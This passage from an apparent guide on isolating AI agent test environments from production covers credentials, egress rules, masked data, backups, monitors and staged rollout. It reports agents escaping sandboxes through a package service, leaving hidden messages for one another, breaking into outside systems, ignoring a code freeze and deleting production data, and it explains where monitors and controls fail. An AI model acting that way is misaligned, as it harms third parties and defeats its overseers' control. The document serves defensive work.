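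Whether an agent recognises a test probably matters less for honest mistakes than for deliberate acts. An agent that confuses two customers with similar names has misread the records, and it would presumably misread them in production too. Blackmail or the use of a stray password involves a choice, which a belief about being tested is more likely to affect. No study described here has compared the two kinds of error, but a team could easily do so by running the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test (a server called "mock", customers called "Test User") and once without them, and comparing the rates of each kind. If the rates differ between versions, the team knows to remove those signs. If they match, the agent may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

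### Better copies or live connections

Some evaluators conclude that isolated tests predict live behaviour too poorly and that a serious test needs a live connection. UK AISI gave its hacking agents internet access partly for this reason, and Irregular may have done the same. The concern is well founded because, as Li, Fung and colleagues note, researchers have not validated any of the 40 benchmarks against records of real incidents. Every simulated service also leaves something out, and builders tend to leave out the things they didn't think of, which are the same things that cause surprises.

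The reply is that realism depends on what the agent observes, not on whether its actions have real effects. For example, an agent that sends an invoice sees only the request and the response. If a copy returns the same response, with the same delay and the same errors, the agent can't tell that no customer was billed. On this view, a team that finds its mock unconvincing should improve the mock.

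A live connection doesn't guarantee a realistic test. The agents that broke into real companies had been given fictional targets, prompts containing false statements and, in several cases, exercises that didn't work. Although the systems were real, the agents behaved as people do in a game. The results are therefore hard to apply to ordinary work, even though the agents did actual damage.

Which of the two positions is right depends on whether a copy can reproduce the hazard the team is worried about. For many of the accidents described earlier, it can. A team can use invented data to recreate tests that share a database with the live site, a token with too much access, or a vague request to delete "the old one". Wang and colleagues did this for dozens of published incidents.

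A copy works less well when the danger depends on how outsiders respond. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, a security company's scanner installed it. A programmer building a mock package registry would have had to know about such scanners to include one. Similarly, a mock would have included the maintainer whom an agent pressed to accept its code only if the programmer had thought to add one. A team can save part of the public web and serve those pages to the agent, but the agent will soon request a page that wasn't saved.

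Even then, the team can often limit the live part. A read-only connection to public help pages, like the one Nubank allows, exposes much less than open internet access, as long as the agent cannot put private data into its searches. Alternatively, a script can visit the live service and collect what the copy needs, as with ClawsBench's recordings.

A simulated service needs upkeep to keep matching the original. One that matched in March may give testers misleading results by September, and a small company may not have anyone to check it. Such a company would usually do better with a vendor's test mode, if there is one, than with an ambitious simulation that nobody maintains.

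Better copies also don't remove the need for evidence from live use. Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation to decide which versions to test live, but they still rely on trials with real customers for the final decision. In those trials, the agent has its normal safeguards and is doing a task the bank wants done, and a bad result affects only one part of the service. A capability evaluation with the safeguards switched off has none of those protections, so a live connection is much harder to justify.

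## Isolating test environments from production

A team can close most routes from a test to a live system before the agent starts, without predicting the agent's behaviour. The practices below are in the order a team would apply them. Researchers have tested only a few of them in controlled experiments, so much of the evidence comes from incidents where a practice was missing.

### Listing connections and their owners

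The reach procedure produces a list of everything the agent can get to. Next to each connection, the team records its production status, how somebody checked that status, and one named owner. The owner decides whether the tests still need the connection and removes it if they don't.

Confirming that a test environment is isolated from production takes more than reading its label. For a database, somebody can add a harmless record through the test connection, such as a customer called "Staging check 14 March", and then look for it in production. If the record appears there, the test database is live. This check would have revealed Replit's shared database in a few minutes. For a payment or email service, the owner can compare the key in the test settings with the live keys in the vendor's dashboard.

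The list of connections goes out of date as soon as anyone changes a setting. Before every run, a script could compare the current addresses and keys with the list and block the run if they differ. This would catch a change like the forgotten email key in the blog post's story, but not a connection that nobody listed, such as a token in an old log.

Many agents save notes from one session for use in the next, and this memory is easy to overlook when isolating a test environment. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that test material can get into a production agent's memory and later change how the agent treats real users. A memory store shared by test and production agents is therefore a live connection to production, even if it holds no customer records.

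### Separate accounts, networks and model projects

A broad credential works on both staging and production when they share a cloud account. With separate accounts, a credential from the test account gives no access to production unless somebody has granted it. If the networks are also separate, the test machines have no route to production's addresses, even if the agent finds a valid password. Giving tests their own project for the model endpoint stops a runaway test from using up production's quota.

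In Kaya and colleagues' database experiments, an agent ran a clean-up in production that was meant for staging. Separate accounts would have prevented this, because an agent whose account existed only in staging could not have logged in to production.

The best controlled evidence for separating test environments from production is Wang and colleagues' replication of the Replit deletion. Agents in the replication destroyed production records only when the tests shared the live database.

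Separation fails when something reconnects the test environment to production, as the old test application did at Microsoft. Build servers, which assemble and release software, are another common link because they often serve every environment and hold production credentials. An agent that can edit the release script in a code repository might get the build server to run the agent's commands against production.

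Separate accounts also take work to maintain, which is why Grigorev still doesn't use them. That reason is weaker for a company that has several engineers and holds other people's data.

### Short-lived credentials for one environment

An agent needs some credentials to do its job. A team can limit what they expose by issuing them for each run:

1. The program that starts the test runs outside the sandbox. It requests a credential for the staging account from a vault or identity service.
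2. The service issues a credential that permits only the operations the test needs and expires after, say, an hour.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox attaches the credential to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees it.
4. When the run ends, the starting program revokes the credential.

AWS gives similar advice for security tests, where testers deliberately attack an agent. It recommends keeping test credentials in a vault, replacing them after each round and checking the logs for unauthorised use. It notes that long-lived credentials can end up in test logs and findings reports.

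Giving a credential a short lifetime helps if it leaks, because a thief who finds it a week later can't use it, but does little against a mistake during the run. The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume with an old token could also have done so with one that expired after an hour.

Long runs also complicate credential expiry. According to Anthropic, the runs in its four hacking incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A test that long needs a service that keeps renewing the credential, and the team then has to keep the agent from requesting one with broader access.

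The team must also keep live keys out of everything the agent can read. It is safer to start the sandbox with an empty home folder and copy in only the files the task needs than to search a developer's laptop for secrets and delete them, which works only if the search finds them all. The empty folder also keeps out saved sign-ins, like the one agents used in Wang and colleagues' health portal replication.

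### Binding each tool to its target

Many tools let the agent choose where a command goes. If a tool such as `run_query` accepts a server address as well as a command, the agent can give it the production server's address by mistake. The team can remove that choice by having the tool accept only the command and read the address from settings stored outside the sandbox.

The tool can also check the target before its first command. Most cloud providers give each database server a unique identifier, and the tool can stop if the identifier isn't on a list of test servers. A marker stored in the data, such as a row that reads "staging", is less reliable. When somebody restores a production backup into staging, the marker changes to "production" and every test stops. The team will probably write a script to correct the marker, and somebody may later run that script on production by mistake.

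Ji and colleagues found that mentioning production barely affected agents' behaviour, which is a good reason to take the choice away from the agent. Replit applies the same principle by using separate database addresses.

Binding fails if the agent can change the setting, as Claude did when it replaced Grigorev's state file. It also does little to restrain an agent with a shell, which can open its own connection to any address the network allows. Accounts, credentials and network rules then have to provide the protection.

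### Blocking egress and examining permitted services

A test environment should have no outbound network access by default. The team then allows only the destinations the test needs, such as the model endpoint. This restriction guards against leaks, messages to real people and attacks on outsiders, whichever tool the agent uses. It fails if the agent can use a permitted service to do what the sandbox prevents.

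OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a failure. Agents had access to an internal package service, which was connected to the internet so it could download packages. They exploited flaws in the service to send requests to the wider internet. They also left files there as messages for one another, although the company had meant them to work separately. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which cleared the messages, but by about 8 July agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave messages.

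The package service was therefore part of the boundary. For any service on the permitted list, a team should ask:

- What can it contact on the agent's behalf?
- Can the agent store anything in it?
- Can other agents read what is stored there?
- Which credentials does it hold?

The answers to all four questions are reassuring for a read-only package store that is filled in advance and has no internet connection or credentials. But an agent may need a package that nobody included.

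A permitted connection can also reveal information. UK AISI put an agent running in OpenClaw in a sandbox that blocked all outside traffic except through internal proxies to language models. When asked to find out whatever it could about its surroundings, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud set-up. Some clues were in domain names and the certificates that servers use to prove their identity. The agent attacked nothing, but a model that can tell it is running at a testing institute has strong evidence that it is in a test.

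Blocking the internet can also break a task that depends on it, so a team that restricts network access should check that the tests still work.

### Synthetic and masked data

Even in a well-isolated environment, tool results go to the model's provider, and a mistake in the network settings could let them reach other systems. Using invented or masked records reduces what such a leak would reveal.

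Masking can leave enough detail to identify people. Suppose a table has no names but keeps each customer's postcode area, sex and full date of birth. An area has 20,000 residents, with ages spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. With m combinations and n residents, the chance that a particular resident shares a combination with nobody else is

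(1 − 1/m)^(n − 1)

which comes to about 71% here. Anyone with another list that contains the same details and people's names, such as a club's membership records, could attach names to many of the masked rows. The other columns would then reveal those people's purchases or debts.

If the team keeps only the month and year of birth, the number of combinations falls to 1,920. Each covers about ten residents on average, and the expected number of residents with a unique combination is less than one. Real ages aren't evenly spread, so a 101-year-old may still stand out. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires every combination in the table to cover at least k people. The team makes values less precise or removes rows until the table meets this requirement.

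Tests often need more detail than this allows. A test of whether an agent finds all of a customer's orders, for example, needs the same masked customer number in every table. Somebody who recognises one unusual purchase can then use that number to read the rest of the customer's history.

Synthetic records avoid this problem if they are entirely invented. A model that generates them from real data may reproduce a real row, so the team should check the synthetic records against the real ones. Invented data also tends to be too tidy. Real databases contain customers with two accounts, misspelt towns and refunds larger than the original payment, and these are often what confuse an agent. The team can write such cases by hand after reading about past mistakes.

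Masking that replaces real people with invented ones prevents a leaked row from exposing anyone's personal data. However, none of the experiments described earlier compared masked data with real data, so they don't show how much masking reduces harm from agents.

### Backups and delayed deletion

Backups worked well in Kaya and colleagues' experiments, but they help only if they survive the accident, and Grigorev and Crane both had reason to doubt that they would.

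In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the failure domain, the set of things that one fault can destroy together. A team can check whether any credential within the agent's reach could delete a backup, either directly or by creating a new account that could. If so, the backup belongs in a separate account, which should fetch copies from production using its own read-only credential so that production holds no credential that can delete them.

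Regular test restores show whether a backup works, but they can succeed even when the recovery procedure has a flaw. Jarmak points out that the procedure may depend on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery. The person running the test should therefore use only credentials that would survive the accident being rehearsed.

Delaying deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. With a 48-hour delay like Railway's, a deletion an agent requested at 6 p.m. on a Friday would take effect at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A company where nobody monitors the systems at weekends needs either a longer delay or an alert that reaches somebody at home.

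A delay on deletion covers only what the system recognises as deletion. If an agent sets every price to zero, the change takes effect at once because nothing has been deleted. The delay is also useless if the agent's credential can switch it off.

### Checks before, during and after a run

Isolation settings can be configured wrongly, so a team should test them before each run. A script can try to open an outside website, log in to the production database with the test credential and write to a live folder. Each attempt should fail. The script should also confirm that the permitted connections work, because the attempts would also fail if the network were down.

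For hacking evaluations, Anthropic recommends a tougher check. The model under test examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the sandbox sits inside another one. This check would be excessive for most office agents. One failed escape also doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure, so Anthropic suggests testing at length before an evaluation with hundreds or thousands of runs.

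Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's figures support this advice. Before its incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 tasks, about 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Difficulty probably wasn't the only cause of this behaviour, but a task that can't be finished evidently gives an agent more reason to stray from it.

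During a run, a monitor can compare each action with the permitted scope and stop the run if the agent goes beyond it. Reading the logs afterwards takes fewer resources but happens too late to prevent harm. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught its incidents.

Anthropic later tested its new live monitors on the incidents and reported that they caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI estimated that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but the companies already knew what they were looking for. OpenAI had improved its monitor with hindsight, so its estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would do on a different incident.

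Logs can also miss forbidden actions. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, give the example of an agent that runs a script called `audit.py` while editing a document. The script secretly creates a forbidden folder, and a later step removes it. The log records only that the script ran, and the final state of the machine shows no sign of the folder.

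Fu and colleagues write down a few conditions in advance, such as "this folder must never exist", and check them after every tool call. This takes much less work than recording the whole machine each time. They also provide a local server that acts as the attacker and receives any fake data the agent sends, so the tester can see whether a leak would have succeeded without letting anything out.

After the run, the team saves the logs where the agent can't write, then destroys the environment and builds a new one from a clean copy. It should also revoke the credentials and clear the agent's memory and any shared services. UK AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left on GitHub, so resetting the virtual machines alone would not have separated the runs. A reset also doesn't repair the original flaw, as OpenAI found when its agents returned to the rebuilt package service.

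### A staging environment before and after

The agent that tidied customer records in the earlier example had five connections, two of them live. Here is the same environment with more detail about its settings, and how it might look after the team applies these practices.

| Connection and owner | Before | After | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint (platform engineer) | Live; shares production's project and spending limit | Live; own project with a hard limit; a proxy holds the key | The provider still receives every tool result |
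| Customer database (database administrator) | Copy with real names; its login also works on production | Copy with masked records; its login exists only in staging | Somebody could identify an unusual customer |
| Payment service (head of payments) | Vendor test mode; an old live key is in the same settings file | Vendor test mode; a proxy holds the test key, and the live key is gone | Test mode may accept a payment that the live service would refuse |
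| Email sender (support manager) | Mock that always answers "sent" | Simulated mailbox that stores messages and delivers none | It may not imitate bounced messages |
| File storage (web developer) | Live; the public website's own folder | Copy in the test account, reset after each run | The copied files may contain passwords |

The file storage should come first, because a single mistaken command there could damage the public website. The old payment key should come second. The "before" column lists the payment service as a vendor test mode, which is correct for the tool, but an agent that read the settings file could have used the old key to charge real cards.

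The mock email sender was already safe, but it hid mistakes. The team replaced it with a simulated mailbox, where people can read what the agent would have sent and to whom.

Before each run, the team's script makes six attempts:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open an outside website | Blocked |
| Log in to the production database with the staging login | Refused |
| Write to the public website's folder | Refused |
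| Find a live payment key in the agent's files or settings | Nothing found |
| Call the model through the proxy | Works |
| Read a masked record from the staging database | Works |

The run starts only if all six results match. A runaway agent could at worst use the one remaining live connection to spend up to the test project's limit and send masked records to the provider.

### From mocks to live access

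An agent that will eventually work on live systems has to meet them at some point. The team can control how much it exposes at each stage, as with this agent that issues refunds:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Mocks | Call tools that change nothing | Whether it chooses sensible tools and amounts |
| Simulated services | Change invented accounts | Whether it pays twice or corrupts records over a long task |
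| Read-only live data | Read real cases and propose refunds that nobody carries out | Whether its decisions suit real customers |
| Limited live writes | Issue small refunds after a person approves each one | How it copes with real delays, errors and complaints |

The read-only stage is especially useful because staff can compare the agent's proposals with their own decisions. The agent can't make wrong payments at this stage, but it can read real customers' data, so the egress rules matter more than in the two earlier stages. The agent should read from a replica, since a badly written query can slow down a live database even when it changes nothing.

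Suppose staff review 600 independent proposals and find none harmful. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of proposals are harmful. If the agent later issues 20 refunds a day, that could still mean one harmful refund every ten days, so approval remains worthwhile.

A cap limits the damage even if nobody knows how reliable the agent is. With a maximum of $50 per refund and 20 refunds a day, the agent can't pay out more than $1,000 in a day, even if every refund is wrong and no reviewer catches the errors. The payment service or a proxy has to enforce the cap, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt, as happened with Lemkin's code freeze.

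Approval steps need the same kind of enforcement. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that stops the action. One test is to reject a refund on purpose and confirm that no money moves. The reviewer also needs to see the customer, the amount and any earlier refund.

Good results with one type of action are weak evidence about another. Jarmak therefore recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time. An agent that has issued refunds well for three months should still start with a mock of any tool the team adds for changing addresses. A new model should also go back at least to the read-only stage, since the earlier results came from its predecessor.

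The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, also tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the agency advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and safeguards improve. Neither source gives a number of clean runs required before moving to the next stage, and the right number depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Jarmak's review draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, but Jarmak acknowledges that the strength of the evidence varies by topic.

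### What the standards require

Before AI agents became common, several widely used standards required companies to separate test systems from production. These standards differ in who must follow them and how strict they are.

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is an international standard for managing information security. Control 8.31 requires an organisation to separate and secure its development, testing and production environments. Control 8.33 requires it to select, protect and manage test information appropriately. Neither control prescribes a method. The standard is voluntary, but many companies seek certification because customers ask for it. A certified company must apply each control or justify leaving it out.

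NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires an organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the operational one (CM-4(1)). NIST explains that the separation should stop test activity from affecting operations and stop operational information from reaching the test environment by accident. SA-3(2) requires the organisation to approve, document and control the use of live data in systems that are not yet in production, and to protect those systems as strictly as the data requires.

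US federal agencies must use the catalogue, but not every control in it. Only the standard set for high-impact systems, where a failure could cause severe harm, includes CM-4(1). No standard set includes SA-3(2), so it applies only where an agency or a more specific rule adds it.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds companies that store, process or transmit card data, through their contracts with banks and card companies. Under Requirement 6.5, companies must separate pre-production systems from production and enforce the separation with access controls. They may not use live card numbers in pre-production unless those systems have the same protection as the rest of the card data environment. They must also remove test data and test accounts before a system goes live.

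None of these provisions mentions AI agents, but they cover an agent's staging environment like any other. A company could still show an auditor separate accounts, networks and databases for staging and production while an old production token sits in a project folder where an agent could find it.

In its guidance for agents, AWS advises customers to give test agents their own memory, tools and permissions, to use mocks where a test doesn't need the real service, and to use both network controls and access rules to block routes to production. It also advises testers to list what is in and out of scope before each assessment. The guidance concerns deliberate attacks on an agent, but the same measures suit ordinary tests. AWS rates the risk of ignoring this advice as "medium", which seems low for a test that could send an agent's malicious commands to a production database.

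NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) introduces joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on designing, developing and using AI agents. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and only the access it needs, and testing it throughout its life. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that people should approve high-impact actions.

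| Rule | Whom it binds | Written for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, 8.31 and 8.33 | Organisations that seek certification or promise compliance | No |
| NIST SP 800-53, CM-4(1) | US federal agencies, for high-impact systems | No |
| NIST SP 800-53, SA-3(2) | US federal systems to which an agency or another rule applies it | No |
| PCI DSS, 6.5 | Companies that handle payment card data, by contract | No |
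| AWS's guidance | Nobody; it is advice to customers | Yes |
| The six agencies' joint guidance | Nobody; it is advice to organisations | Yes |

Therefore, only the non-binding advice mentions agents. A company that wants more than general separation can write its own requirements into supplier contracts, such as a network check before every run.

### Changes at the laboratories after July 2026

The hacking incidents led Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI to change how they run evaluations. All three now rely on more than the sandbox's settings, but they treat internet access differently.

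Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now runs cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model, and the model's keys stay outside the sandbox. A live monitor can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards must commit to similar rules. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed internal and external cyber evaluations.

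The company had already begun a large security effort in April, which included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. When it later checked its recent internal evaluations, it found several sandbox mistakes that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

OpenAI is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and has built more network controls, so that one compromised service, such as the package service, should no longer be enough to give agents internet access. For models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in every evaluation that uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

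AISI still expects some cyber evaluations to need the internet. It is extending the finer network controls from its other evaluations to its cyber ranges and building monitors that can block an action during a run. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Allowing some connections keeps the tests more realistic than blocking them all, but AISI has to judge correctly which connections are safe, and it misjudged that in July.

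Several layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If failures are independent, network settings that are wrong in one run out of 100 and a monitor that misses one harmful run in ten will both fail in one run out of 1,000. The failures may not be independent, as in the Mythos 5 attack, which the monitor missed. A monitor that relies on the same false description as the agent can fail in exactly the runs where the network is open, so it should have its own record of where the traffic is going.

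After the incident, OpenAI also built a test that measured how much the missing safeguards had contributed. Models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI's post doesn't give the rates, and the result comes from one kind of hacking task. It is still a good reason to leave production safeguards on when testing an ordinary product, where the team doesn't need to measure what the model can do without them.
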